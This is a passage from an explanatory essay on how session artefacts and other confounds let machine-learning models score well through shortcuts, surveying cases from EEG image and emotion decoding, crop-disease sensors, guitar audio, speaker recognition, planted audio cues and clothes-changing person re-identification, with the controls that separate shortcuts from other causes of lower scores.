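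Something other than the class may account for part of these 25 points. Palazzo and colleagues recorded the 40 single-class blocks in four sessions of ten, separated by rests that kept the volunteers attentive, but recorded the shuffled pictures without interruption. If electrodes shifted or a person's state changed during a rest, a model could recognise the session, which would narrow the choice from 40 classes to 10. The shuffled recordings also had half as many pictures.

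The 15.8% and 19.6% results are also well above the 5% chance level, so the group's own data contain a noticeable trace of the block with the 14–70 Hz filter. "Near chance" better describes the results with their other two filter settings.

Training on all persons together evidently does not protect EEG-ChannelNet, the network that produced the 48.8%, from the shortcut. Palazzo and colleagues argue that such pooling does protect against it, because each person's signal drifts differently. In one experiment, they deliberately filtered the signals in the wrong direction, which imposed a strong artificial pattern over time. Pooling the persons then lowered the convolutional network's score on single-class blocks from 66.8% to 8.7%, which fits their argument, but raised EEG-ChannelNet's score from 80.3% to 91.6%. One possible reason is that a network like EEG-ChannelNet can first identify the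 person and then apply a separate rule for that person.

Their objection is reasonable, but their evidence on the length of the recordings is suggestive at best. They list four experiments in which accuracy above chance rises with duration, from 4.4 points at about 4 minutes to 17.1 at 11 minutes, 50.3 at 23 minutes and 61.9 at 28 minutes. These experiments also differed in other ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of duration. The two short ones come from one laboratory and the two long ones from the other, with different equipment. The shortest used blank screens and the rest used block labels, and the longest showed film clips that lasted eight times as long as a picture.

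Both laboratories did agree that models score poorly on the true classes in shuffled recordings. Palazzo and colleagues' models scored between 2.1% and 3.0% on theirs. Lack of attention is a less convincing explanation here, because these recordings were half as long. The group argues that the shuffled design suppresses the relevant responses. At two pictures a second, the response to one picture is still going on when the next appears, and this does less harm if both pictures belong to the same class. They add that a viewer who has seen 50 dogs in a row will notice that the pictures share a class.

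That last point is probably true, but it means a model could succeed because the viewer is thinking about dogs for 25 seconds, without decoding the response to any single photograph. The exchange leaves little doubt that drift produced a large part of the original 82.9%. Accuracy is still 30% to 50% after filtering, but these recordings can't show how much of that comes from the pictures and how much from the viewer's expectations or other traces of the block.

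### Later rounds of the dispute

The group presented EEG-ChannelNet in a longer paper, *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features*, in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues replied in the same journal, in *Confounds in the Data*, that the new model and its analysis did not remove the confound in the recordings.

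Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, examined the question using a large new data set without that confound. They added up many trials of the same class into "supertrials" before training and testing. Adding n trials multiplies the shared response by n but independent noise only by √n, so 25 trials make the ratio of response to noise five times as high. With supertrials, some of the older methods did better than chance, but EEG-ChannelNet did not.

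This result suggests that EEG does contain information about a picture's class even when the recording block doesn't reveal it, and that the chance-level scores on shuffled single trials partly reflect the noise in a single trial. But the network with the best score on the disputed recordings was not among those that could detect this information. In their *Rebuttal*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2024) called the evaluation ineffective and unfair, and said that its claims had no basis in the neuroscience literature. Averaging over random samples of a class does change the task, since a network designed for single trials may not suit supertrials.

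### Blocks and trials in other EEG tasks

Similar designs are still in use. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies that try to tell from EEG which letter a person is writing. In two of them, volunteers wrote all the samples of a letter in one block. The published errors reveal the shortcut, because they are mostly confusions between letters from neighbouring blocks, whereas a decoder that uses hand movements should confuse letters with similar shapes. This check requires only a table of errors and the order of recording, so readers can apply it to a finished study.

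In another data set, each character of "HELLO, WORLD!" had its own box on a tablet, and the volunteers looked at the box while writing. A published decoder reached 94%. Ravishankar and colleagues got 85.6% from a single component of the signal that reflected horizontal eye movement. The letter L occurs in several boxes, so unlike a letter with only one box, it was recorded under different conditions. They used it to test whether a decoder recognised the same letter in a new place, and the decoder did not.

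They don't think filtering and cleaning can fix such designs, because a classifier will almost always find some remaining trace. In their own recordings, they mixed four letters so that the same letter never appeared twice in a row, and they kept the training and test trials in separate stretches of time. The best model, a small specialised one, reached 41.3% accuracy, where chance is 25%. Large models pretrained on many EEG collections did worse.

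Hearing research has a related problem within single trials. In a typical experiment, a volunteer hears two people talking at once and listens to one of them for the whole trial. A decoder must identify that talker from one second of EEG. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *CoupleFlow*, note that several recent decoders have reported accuracies of 95–97%, but with training and test windows from the same trials. Since the right answer stays the same throughout a trial, a decoder only has to recognise the trial. They cite Rotaru and colleagues (2024), who report that accuracy falls to near chance when the test windows come from other trials.

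Here, unlike with the 40 picture classes, each answer is correct in several trials, so evaluators can hold out whole trials. That is not enough when the experimenters play the same stories several times. Alavi and Williamson therefore compared the sound recordings, grouped the trials with the same speech, and kept each group on one side of the split.

They also built a check that needs no held-out data. They shifted a trial's EEG by at least 2 seconds relative to its sound, so the signal kept whatever identifies the trial but no longer lined up with the speech. A decoder that recognises trials would do as well as before, while one that uses the brain's response to speech should fall to chance, as theirs did. The same check could help with a single long recording if the thing to recognise varies during it. It would not work for the picture blocks, where the class stays the same throughout.

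With these precautions, one second of EEG turns out to contain much less information. Alavi and Williamson found that the accuracy of choosing between two candidates follows

accuracy = Φ(κ√T)

where T is the length of the window in seconds, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ measures how clearly a data set reflects the speech. Their values of κ for EEG range from 0.13 to 0.63. For one second, this gives accuracies between 55% and 74%. To reach 95%, their decoder would need between 7 and 170 seconds of EEG, depending on the data set.

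### Comparing a sensor with a clock

Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, used a program like the one that solves the picture benchmark from the time of each trial. He calls it a timestamp baseline and used it to test systems that diagnose plant diseases from a photograph together with sensor readings, such as temperature, humidity or soil chemistry. Developers often report that the readings improve the diagnosis. But one reading usually applies to many photographs from the same farm on the same day. If most plants photographed that day had the same disease, a system can use the reading to identify the visit and infer the disease from that.

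The baseline needs no held-out session:

1. Train one classifier to predict the disease from the sensor readings alone.
2. Train another of the same type on the date and time alone.
3. Score both on the same test items, next to a program that always gives the most common answer.

If the date and time predict the class as accurately as the readings do, that accuracy is no evidence that the readings measure anything relevant to the plant.

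One of the two data sets, from a Korean competition, contains 5,767 photographs of greenhouse crops in 25 classes, which combine the crop, the disease and its severity. Each photograph comes with a series of sensor readings, but there are only 780 different series. Of the series that several photographs share, 98.4% belong to a single disease. Kang trained random forests under a random split and under a split that kept all photographs with the same series together. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight:

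| Input | Random split | Shared series kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 0.885 | 0.653 |
| Date and time | 0.899 | 0.595 |
| Both | 0.914 | 0.673 |
| Most common class | 0.014 | 0.015 |

Under the random split, predictions from the date and time are about as accurate as predictions from the sensors. The sensor score drops by 0.232, to 0.653, when no test series is also in the training set, so much of the original score came from recognising series the model had been trained on. The remaining 0.653 is hard to interpret because the 780 series come from 64 dates, about 12 per date. A test series therefore usually has others from the same day in the training set, and these may look much alike.

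Holding out whole dates would settle this, but that isn't possible with these data because four of the 25 classes were each photographed on a single date. Holding out that date would remove the class from training. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones would not settle it either, because only one month has test photographs with at least two disease labels that also occur in earlier months, and it has just 35 such photographs.

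The baseline also casts doubt on a published result. A 2024 study on the same data reported that adding sensor readings raised an image classifier's macro-F1 from 0.8779 to 0.9037. On that study's own split, Kang got 0.9095 from the date and time alone. For 91.9% of the test photographs, a training photograph had exactly the same sensor series, and 31.5% of the test photographs were themselves in the training set. This doesn't prove that the published model used the readings only to identify the session, but its score is no evidence that it did more.

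The readings may still be useful even if the date and time predict just as well. Many plant diseases depend on the weather, which changes with the date, so a date can stand in for real growing conditions. Kang tried to get around this with the other data set, which has 274,000 entries from 24 farms. In all seven crops he compared, the date and time did about as well as soil chemistry or better across the whole crop. When he tested the soil readings within single sessions, meaning one farm on one day, their advantage over always guessing the most common answer shrank from 25.1 points to 4.5.

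One would expect that if the readings mainly identified the session, but also if soil really affected disease, because a farm's soil hardly changes in a day. The test removes the real effect along with the shortcut, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. Kang also points out that he had no data set with readings known to be informative, so he couldn't check that the method identifies such readings as informative.

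The larger data set does allow a split by date, so he could measure directly what the sensors add to the photographs. When he trained the 2024 study's type of model on it, the sensor readings raised macro-F1 by 0.0084 under a random split and by 0.0037 on held-out dates. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −0.0041 to 0.0115, so it is compatible with no benefit. Average accuracy per class rose by 1.2 points on held-out dates, with an interval above zero (0.3 to 2.1). Both intervals reflect only the randomness of five training runs on one fixed split, and a different choice of dates could change the result.

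## Does a lower score on new sessions prove that a shortcut was used?

It doesn't, because a new session usually differs from the old ones in more than its artefacts. The subject may have changed or may be doing something else, and the recording may be noisier. Holding sessions out can also leave the model with less training data. With only one or two test sessions, the gap may depend on which ones they happen to be. Each of these explanations calls for its own control:

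| Other explanation | Control | Result that favours it over a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The subject changed | Record the subject again under the old conditions | The score stays low |
| The task or protocol changed | Repeat the old task in a new session | The score recovers |
| The training data shrank | Train on equal amounts under both splits | The gap disappears |
| The new session is noisier | Train and test a model within the new session | This score is low too |
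| Too few sessions were tested | Add test sessions | The gap shrinks or changes sign |

### A guitar recorded in three sessions

Guitarists can play most notes on more than one string, with only slight differences in sound. *Fretiq* (Garg, 2026) describes a small neural network trained to tell which of an electric guitar's six strings was sounding. One player recorded three sessions on one guitar with one amplifier setting. The full-neck session covered all six strings along their length. In the open-string session, the player sounded unfretted strings with varied attack and loudness. In the alternating session, the player alternated between neighbouring strings that gave the same note.

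Under a random split of all 322,215 frames (snapshots of the sound's spectrum), the network was 97.25% accurate. When Garg trained it on the full-neck and alternating sessions and tested it on the open-string session, accuracy was 86.53%, or 10.7 points lower. The style of playing changed along with the session, and Garg writes that the test measures both changes together, so he does not attribute the whole drop to the new session.

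The held-out split also had less training data, at most 165,857 frames compared with about 258,000. Another of Garg's experiments suggests that this hardly mattered. A network trained on 60,294 frames from the same two sessions scored 86.02% on the open strings. That is a drop of half a point with almost two thirds of the frames removed, so removing a third is unlikely to explain a drop of ten points.

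The variety of the training data mattered far more than the amount. A model trained on 60,294 frames from the full-neck session alone reached 60.76% accuracy on the open strings, about 25 points lower than with the same number of frames from both sessions. Holding out the open-string session removes a whole style of playing from the training data, which could explain much of the gap between the two evaluations.

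The random split is also flawed, because it puts neighbouring frames of a sustained note in both the training and test sets. In the set-up that Garg describes, the browser's audio analyser smooths the sound over time by taking three quarters of each spectrum from the one before, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical. An artefact lasting a whole session is less likely to explain the lower score on new sessions. Every session includes all six strings, so such an artefact would not help a model tell them apart, and the sound came through a cable, so no microphone picked up the room.

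The drop also varied by string. It was 0.1 points for the low E string, whose open note no other string can produce in standard tuning, and 19.5 points for the neighboring A string. The random split therefore overestimated performance most where the sound is ambiguous. Either near-copies or an unfamiliar way of playing would have this effect.

Two tests could separate these causes. Garg could hold out whole notes within each session, which would remove the near-copies but leave the session and the playing unchanged. If accuracy fell to about 87% in this test too, near-copies would explain the gap. The player could also repeat the open-string session on another day. Training a model on one of these sessions and testing it on the other would change the session but not the way of playing.

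More test sessions would help in any case. Garg gives a standard deviation of 1.23 points for the 86.53%, but this is the variation over five training runs tested on the same session. As with correlated clips, having many frames does not make up for a lack of sessions. *Scaling Neural Motor Decoding via Decoupled Behavioral Pretraining* (2026), a paper on predicting movement from brain activity, reports variation over training runs and over sessions separately. On one task with six held-out sessions, the new method's advantage was not significant across sessions for either of two networks (p = 0.19 and 0.42).

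A small gap between random-split and held-out scores can be noise. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) compares the two kinds of split in three collections, with two sets of features each. The random-split score minus the held-out score ranges from −1.9 to +4.0 points. Only one collection could be split by true session, and its gaps were −1.9 and +0.2. Training on data from the test session should not make a model worse, so the −1.9 is probably noise, and a gap of +1.9 in the same data would be no more reliable.

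### Did the subject change, or the equipment?

Voices become harder to match within months. *From Voiceprints to User Entities* (2026) tested a speaker recognition network on 373 people recorded over 90 days, comparing each new recording with the speaker's earliest one. The network wrongly rejected 16.4% of genuine matches within a day and 29.7% after 60 to 100 days. These figures cover only recordings made in bedrooms or dormitories, with the speaker in a normal state and normal background noise, so changes in those categories can't explain the rise. But bedrooms can sound very different from one another, and recordings from the same day may match partly because they were made in the same room.

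Changes in equipment are harder to ignore over longer periods. *VoxAging* (2025) tracked 10 English and 10 Mandarin speakers and found that average similarity to the first recording fell below 0.5 after about ten years for the English speakers and eight for the Mandarin speakers. The paper attributes this to ageing voices, but microphones and recording habits also change in ten years, and we can't separate their effects from ageing using the similarity scores alone.

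*VoxKnesset* (2026) tested two programs on a collection of Hebrew speech. The first was trained to estimate age from the voices of different people. When it was applied to recordings of the same person made years apart, the estimated age rose by only one or two years, however long the real interval was. The second, trained on pairs of recordings from the same person, could predict the elapsed time. The recordings therefore do change over the years, but in a different way from how older speakers differ from younger ones. The change may come from how an individual voice ages or from the recording equipment.

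Plotting scores against time can help to distinguish equipment changes from ageing. A new microphone affects everyone from the same date, as the break in the KING telephone recordings did, while the effect of ageing depends on how long ago each person enrolled. If people enrolled in different years, the evaluator can plot scores against both calendar date and time since enrolment. A smooth decline does not rule out an artefact, because sensors also drift smoothly.

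The stronger control is to bring people back and record them with the old equipment in the old room. If the score recovers, the recording conditions caused the drop, and if it stays low, the subject has changed, as a chiffchaff does when its repertoire changes.

### Is the new session harder?

A noisy session lowers the score of any model, including one that uses no shortcut. The within-session control measures how well a model could do in that session. *Recognition and Label-Free Adaptation Across Recording Sessions in Surface-EMG Gesture Decoding* (2026) reports scores within and across sessions for recognising ten people's hand gestures from their muscle signals. For two people, a newer network beat an older linear method by more than 20 points across sessions, so the new sessions contained information that the older method had missed. For one person, the older method was better (an F1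 of 0.652 against 0.598).

In the earlier example with voice and hum, a classifier trained in a third room, with the same hum for both birds, would have a within-session score of 69.1%. This is well below the 98.0% of the random split because the hum no longer distinguishes the birds, but an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the new room is noisier. If the birds had swapped rooms instead, a classifier trained after the swap would score 98.0% by using the new link between bird and hum. The control therefore works only if both birds are recorded under the same conditions in the new session.

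Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a statistical way to break down a loss. They first train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones, and give most weight to the "shared" examples that it can't place. If E(r, x) is the model's average error on examples x when the relation r holds between features and labels, then

new error − old error = [E(old, shared) − E(old, old)] + [E(new, shared) − E(old, shared)] + [E(new, new) − E(new, shared)]

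From left to right, the brackets measure a larger share of difficult but familiar examples, a changed relation between features and labels, and poor performance on unfamiliar examples.

Splitting the loss this way can guide repairs, but it doesn't identify a shortcut. If the birds swap hums, the loss is attributed to a changed relation between features and labels. If both birds move to a far louder room than any in the training data, most of the loss is attributed to unfamiliar examples, although the classifier still relies on the hum. A bird that adopts a neighbour's song would also change the relation between features and labels, without any shortcut. In practice, session artefacts also often make old and new recordings so easy to tell apart that few shared examples remain.

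### Experiments with a planted cue

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by deliberately adding a cue to the data. *Beyond Silence* (2024) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on detectors of fake speech. When the experimenters applied MP3 compression to only the genuine recordings, in both training and test data, the equal error rate was 0%. When they compressed only the fake recordings in the test data, the rate rose above 99%. This reversal is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a fall to chance, because noise can push the error rate toward 50% but not to nearly 100%.

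*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) describes a test with less extreme cues, planted in 16,378 five-second clips. Each clip mixes a target sound, such as a cough or a chainsaw, with an unrelated background 8 decibels quieter, such as rain or footsteps. Each target has four possible backgrounds. The researchers generated 50,116 mixtures and kept about a third after annotators checked that both sounds were audible and distinct.

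In each test, a model receives one or five labelled clips of each of five targets and must label new clips, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. In matched tests, the new clips have the same backgrounds as the labelled clips of their class. In mismatched tests, the backgrounds change and may be ones that accompany other targets. The kinds of target sound, the number of labelled clips and the relative loudness of the background stay the same, so ageing, a new task or a smaller training set cannot explain a lower score in mismatched tests.

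With five labelled clips per target, the results included these:

| Audio network | Method of labelling | Matched | Mismatched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Nearest class average | 71.9% | 61.2% | 10.8 points |
| CLAP | Nearest class average | 95.3% | 87.0% | 8.3 points |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Nearest class average | 94.7% | 85.0% | 9.7 points |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Label propagation | 98.2% | 96.7% | 1.5 points |

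CLAP and Qwen2-Audio, which are large pretrained models but no longer recent, had higher accuracy but still showed the gap. The labelling method made a larger difference. Label propagation also compares the unlabelled clips with each other, so it depends less on the few labelled clips and their backgrounds.

The gap grew with more labelled clips. For CLAP with class averages, it was 3.8 points with one labelled clip per target and 8.3 with five. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples can reinforce the background when it recurs within a class. Their statement that every method suffers a gap is slightly too strong, since three methods scored between 0.1 and 1.6 points higher in the mismatched tests on the small network with one labelled clip.

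The score may be lower because the new backgrounds mask the targets more. To check whether the background was helping, the researchers removed it from the new clips. Accuracy was then higher than in the mismatched tests but lower than in the matched ones. A model that used only the cough should be most accurate on clean clips, so the matched background must have helped. However, clean clips also differ from the labelled clips, which all have backgrounds, and this could lower accuracy somewhat without any shortcut.

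### Four cues that a model used and one that it didn't

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted cues by selecting real recordings instead of mixing sounds. Their classifiers had to distinguish applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each of these targets, they built two data sets with 500 clips per class. In one, every clip of the target also contained a second sound, such as laughter with the applause, and no other clip did. In the other, no clip contained the second sound.

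They trained a classifier on each version and tested it on both. The score averages the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier gets right, so guessing gives 50%. The fall is the score with the cue present minus the score without it:

| Target and cue | Trained with cue: score with → without | Fall | Fall when trained without cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
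| Applause, laughter | 94.3% → 86.8% | 7.5 | −9.8 | 17.3 |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% → 79.7% | −0.6 | −3.5 | 2.9 |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% → 71.3% | 17.6 | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% → 76.7% | 13.0 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% → 57.9% | 26.8 | 0.0 | 26.8 |

Bolaños and colleagues count a cue as learned if the classifier trained with it does significantly worse without it. By that standard, the classifiers learned four of the five cues but not the clock (p = 0.433).

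That comparison does not fully isolate the cue's effect, because the target clips with and without the cue are different recordings and one set may be harder. Classifiers trained without the cue also scored 8.3 points lower on the windless bird clips, so harder clips may account for about half of the 17.6-point fall. For applause, correcting for clip difficulty in the same way makes the cue's effect look more than twice as large as the uncorrected fall. However, unfamiliar laughter may have confused the classifier trained without it, which would inflate the corrected figure.

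The test sets have only about 50 clips per class. If the four scores behind each difference were independent, the difference's 95% margin of error would be roughly 11 to 13 points. Shared test clips should make the real margins smaller, but the evidence is clearly stronger for applause and liquid than for birds and cars.

The ticking clock was present in every dog clip in the training set and in no other clips, so it predicted the label perfectly. Yet there is no good evidence that the classifier used it, and a bark may be easier to detect. Finding a cue that separates the classes therefore does not prove that a model relies on it, and the same limit applies to the session-label test.

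Tests with planted cues show that models do learn to use irrelevant sounds, since ageing, protocol and training size can't explain the result. They also provide cases for checking a diagnostic method. Bolaños and colleagues used their planted cues to check a method that finds the moments in a clip that most affect the classifier's answer, has audio-language models describe them, and collects the descriptions that recur. The method identified laughter, male speech and "speaking", described the wind only as a "continuous sound", and did not falsely flag the clock.

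These experiments don't show how often natural session artefacts have the same effect. Rain and laughter are distinct sounds that a listener can name, while a slightly different microphone position alters the target sound itself. Abu Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures leave out room effects and variation in recording, which are among the most common session artefacts. The cues in the second study were also perfectly correlated with the target, and a natural artefact may be much less reliable. The gaps in these experiments cannot be used to estimate how much of Garg's 10.7 points came from a shortcut.

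### When is "shortcut" the right word?

In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) propose two conditions for calling a cue a shortcut. The cue must be associated with the label in the training data without being part of what the label means, and the model's internal representation must depend on it. They treat a drop in performance as only a symptom of a shortcut, because ordinary changes in recording conditions also cause drops.

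They applied this to fake-speech detectors, using a collection in which genuine and fake recordings differ in their silences. They added four seconds of silence to the end of every test recording. A weighted error score rose from 0.004 to roughly 0.18 for a detector trained on recordings with their silences intact, but fell from 0.203 to about 0.16 for one trained on recordings with some of the silences trimmed. By contrast, a mobile-phone codec raised the two detectors' error scores by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. The codec's similar effect on both detectors looks like ordinary difficulty, but the added silence harmed only the detector with access to the cue, which points to a shortcut.

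Calling a session artefact a shortcut is justified when three results agree. First, the artefact alone, such as the background or the time of recording, predicts the label in the training data. Second, changing the artefact without changing the subject changes the model's answers. This evidence is strongest when the answers move towards the label that the new artefact accompanied in training. Third, the score falls on several new sessions by more than a changed subject, a changed task, less training data or extra noise can explain. The chiffchaff classifier comes close to meeting this standard, since it could identify birds from silent stretches and did worse when their backgrounds were swapped. The only evidence for the guitar network so far is a lower score on one session, so "session gap" is a more accurate term than "shortcut".

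## Can a shortcut survive a held-out-session test?

It can, and the model then scores well on the new sessions too. In the example with voice and hum, the session gap was zero when each individual kept its hum, although the classifier relied on the hum as much as before. A held-out-session test can detect a shortcut only if the model uses the artefact and the artefact's relation to the label differs between training and test sessions:

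P(y | a, train) ≠ P(y | a, test)

Here a is a value of the artefact, such as the sound of running water, and y is a label, such as the name of the first bird. The left side is the probability that a training clip with running water comes from the first bird. The right side is the corresponding probability for clips from the test sessions.

For a model that uses only the artefact, this difference determines how much accuracy it loses. Let ŷ be the model's answer to a, and suppose each value of the artefact is as common in the test sessions as in training. Then

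accuracy lost = Σ P(a) × [P(ŷ | a, train) − P(ŷ | a, test)]

where the sum runs over all values of the artefact. Suppose the first bird always sings by the river in training and the second always in the wood, while in the test sessions each bird is in its usual place 90% of the time and in the other's place 10% of the time. With equal numbers of clips, 90% of the test clips with water come from the first bird. The model loses 10 points, so it scores 90% on new sessions without using the song at all.

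The difference also has to make the shortcut less reliable in the test clips than in the training clips. If the water and the wood pointed to the right bird in 80% of the training clips and 95% of the test clips, the model would do better on the new sessions and the gap would be negative.

Before training a model, an evaluator who has noted each session's place and device can count how often each place and device occurs with each label in the training and held-out sessions. If the proportions match, the split can't detect a shortcut based on place or device. Artefacts that nobody noted require other tests.

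### Cues that stay with the individual

People often use the same phone or headset for years, and zoo animals may stay in one enclosure. Clothing is the best-documented cue of this kind because researchers later built tests that removed it.

Person re-identification means recognising the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. In older benchmarks such as Market-1501, each person wears the same clothes in every camera view. Testing on new cameras and new people doesn't reveal whether a model relies on clothing, because two pictures with the same outfit still nearly always show the same person.

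*Person Re-identification by Contour Sketch under Moderate Clothing Change* (2020) introduced the PRCC dataset to break this link. It shows 221 people, first in the same clothes in two rooms, then in other clothes on another day. The score is rank-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures whose most similar reference picture shows the right person. PCB, a strong network at the time, scored 92.3% on Market-1501 but only 22.9% on PRCC when the clothes changed. It scored 99.8% on PRCC when the clothes stayed the same, according to *Semantic-guided Pixel Sampling for Cloth-Changing Person Re-identification* (2021).

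The day changed along with the clothes, so hair or lighting may account for part of the loss. But changing only the room did little harm, since the 99.8% already involves a change of room. *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020) compares camera pairs with and without a change of outfit in another dataset, and reports that neural networks' performance dropped by about 30% to 50% when the outfit changed.

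Newer methods have narrowed the difference but not closed it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, list these rank-1 scores on PRCC:

| Method | Same clothes | Changed clothes |
|---|---|---|
| TransReID (2021) | 100% | 46.6% |
| CAL (2022) | 100% | 55.2% |
| CSCI (2025) | 100% | 66.2% |
| DIFFER (2025) | 99.9% | 68.5% |
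| Ortho-ReID (2026) | 100% | 74.4% |

Methods that score about the same on the same-clothes test can differ by almost 28 points when people change clothes. Ortho-ReID, Kim and Kim's own method, uses written descriptions of the clothes to find which directions in the network's output represent clothing, then penalises the network for using those directions to represent identity. The penalty raised accuracy from 70.6% to 74.4%.

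Combining same-clothes and changed-clothes test pictures in one score hides a model's reliance on clothing. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022) defines a "general" setting that counts matches in either the same or different clothes. On the LTCC dataset, Ortho-ReID scores 85.4% in the general setting but 56.1% when only matches in changed clothes count. Evaluators should therefore report results for changed and unchanged cues separately.

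An evaluator can expose other persistent cues by having participants exchange headsets or phones for a session. If animals can't change enclosures, testing the model on the background alone can at least show whether the enclosure identifies them.

A whole group of speakers can also share a cue. Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022), in *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases to validate automatic dysarthric speech classification approaches*, studied two collections that researchers commonly use to test dysarthria detectors. They trained seven classifiers once on speech and once on the stretches between words, always holding out one speaker completely. On UA-Speech, all seven did at least as well on the stretches without speech, where two identified every speaker's group correctly. On TORGO, one network scored 71.1% on speech and 100% on the stretches without it.

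The patients' recordings were noisier, with an estimated signal-to-noise ratio 11 decibels below the healthy speakers' in UA-Speech and 6 decibels below in TORGO. Recordings of a patient left out of training therefore still have noise similar to the other patients'. The gaps between words may also contain breathing or slurred sounds that the software didn't recognise as speech, so the room may not explain every correct answer.

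Training on one collection and testing on the other might not expose this shortcut, because the patients' recordings are noisier in both. The background-only test that Schu and colleagues used exposes it. Recording patients and healthy speakers alternately in the same room would produce a better collection.

### Sessions that are too short

If the ornithologist counts recordings made minutes apart as separate sessions, like the back-to-back EEG runs in Schroeder and colleagues' study, the two probabilities are almost equal again.

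She can check for this by merging each day's sessions into one and repeating the evaluation with the same number of training clips. If the score falls, the shorter sessions shared something that helped the model. If even whole days are too short, as they may have been for the chiffchaffs, she can also plot each test session's score against the time to the nearest training session. Scores that fall as the gap grows could still reflect a change in the song.

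### New viewers, same videos

A shortcut can survive a held-out test if evaluators hold out the wrong unit, even when they hold out plenty of data. In many EEG studies of emotion, volunteers watch film clips chosen to make them happy, sad or afraid, and a model must recognise the emotion. The recordings are often labelled by clip, so the right answer for a sad clip is "sad" even if the viewer was bored. Researchers commonly test on people who were absent from training but watch the same clips, and some recent studies report accuracies above 90%.

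Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, write the label as y = π(z), where z is the video and π is the fixed list that gives each video its emotion. Holding out people doesn't change π, so if we treat the video as the artefact a, P(y | a) is 1 for the listed emotion in both training and test data, and the difference between the two is zero. A model can exploit the video in the same way as a recording condition, although the video isn't one.

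Xu and Plataniotis tested three published methods, CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST, on two datasets. In FACED, 123 people watched 28 clips. In SEED, 15 people watched 15 clips in each of three sessions. All three methods first train an encoder, a network that turns EEG into a list of numbers, to produce similar lists for different people who watch the same clip. A separate classifier then learns to identify the emotion from the list. The first step may encourage the encoder to represent the clip, although Xu and Plataniotis did not test whether it is the cause.

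To see whether the encoders' output reveals the video, they trained a simple linear classifier, known as a probe, to name the video and tested it on new people:

| Data | Chance | Ceiling from knowing only the emotion | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACED, 2 classes of emotion | 4.2% | 8.3% | 27.0–58.5% |
| FACED, 9 classes | 3.6% | 33.3% | 25.5–55.3% |
| SEED, 3 classes | 6.7% | 20.0% | 40.3–43.9% |

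The probe identifies the correct clip six to fifteen times as often as chance. The upper figure is less impressive because it comes from the nine-class data, where most emotions have only three clips. A model that recognised only the emotion could guess the clip a third of the time. The best probe on that data scores 1.7 times this emotion-only ceiling, and the MSHCL probe doesn't reach it. In the other two rows, every probe scores at least twice the ceiling.

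Xu and Plataniotis also ran a test much like the session-label test. They sorted the videos into arbitrary groups, each with one video from every emotion, so recognising the emotion could not help a classifier name the group. When tested on new people, the classifiers scored 6 to 47 points higher for videos from the training set than for new videos. The classifiers had therefore learned features of particular videos that carry over from one viewer to another.

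### Holding out the viewers and the videos together

To expose this shortcut, a split must hold out people and videos at the same time. Xu and Plataniotis tested the same classifiers on new people in two ways, once with videos from the training set and once with videos the classifiers had not trained on. Neither the people nor the amount of training data could therefore explain a difference between the two tests.

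They repeated everything with shuffled training labels, to measure what the procedure reports when there is nothing to learn. For the two-class version of FACED, where chance is 50%, the results were:

| Method | Familiar videos | New videos | Familiar videos, shuffled labels | New videos, shuffled labels | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 55.3% | 61.7% | 17.9 points |
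| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 55.4% | 58.4% | 5.4 points |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 60.1% | 26.1 points |

The corrected loss is the loss with true labels minus the loss with shuffled labels. For CLISA, it is (71.7 − 60.2) − (55.3 − 61.7) = 17.9 points. Over all the data, it ranged from 2.2 to 44.4 points. MSHCL has no result for SEED because the rerun reached only 48.2% accuracy, compared with the published 89.3%.

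The columns for new videos look worse for two of the methods than the losses suggest. CLISA scores 60.2% with true labels and 61.7% with shuffled ones, and DAEST scores barely higher with true labels than with shuffled ones. These results don't show that either method can recognise emotion in a new person watching a new video. MSHCL probably can, since it scores almost 16 points higher with true labels than with shuffled ones.

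DAEST's 44.4-point loss on nine emotions may overstate the effect of memorisation. Each test block covered three emotions, the same three that had lost training videos. The classifier therefore had less training material for the emotions it was tested on, which could lower its score even without memorisation.

Another check is to use collections such as DEAP, where viewers report their own emotions. Different viewers can give the same clip different labels, so a model can't determine the label just by recognising the clip.

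### When new speakers do make a difference

In emotion recognition from speech, holding out speakers has a much larger effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) tested seven model configurations from five papers on three collections of acted speech, first under a random split and then on speakers absent from training. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 points across the 21 combinations.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute this to models that recognise the speaker instead of the emotion. That can't be the whole mechanism. The actors perform every emotion, so a model can infer little about the emotion from the speaker's identity alone. However, a model could learn what each actor sounds like when angry, which would help little with a new actor.

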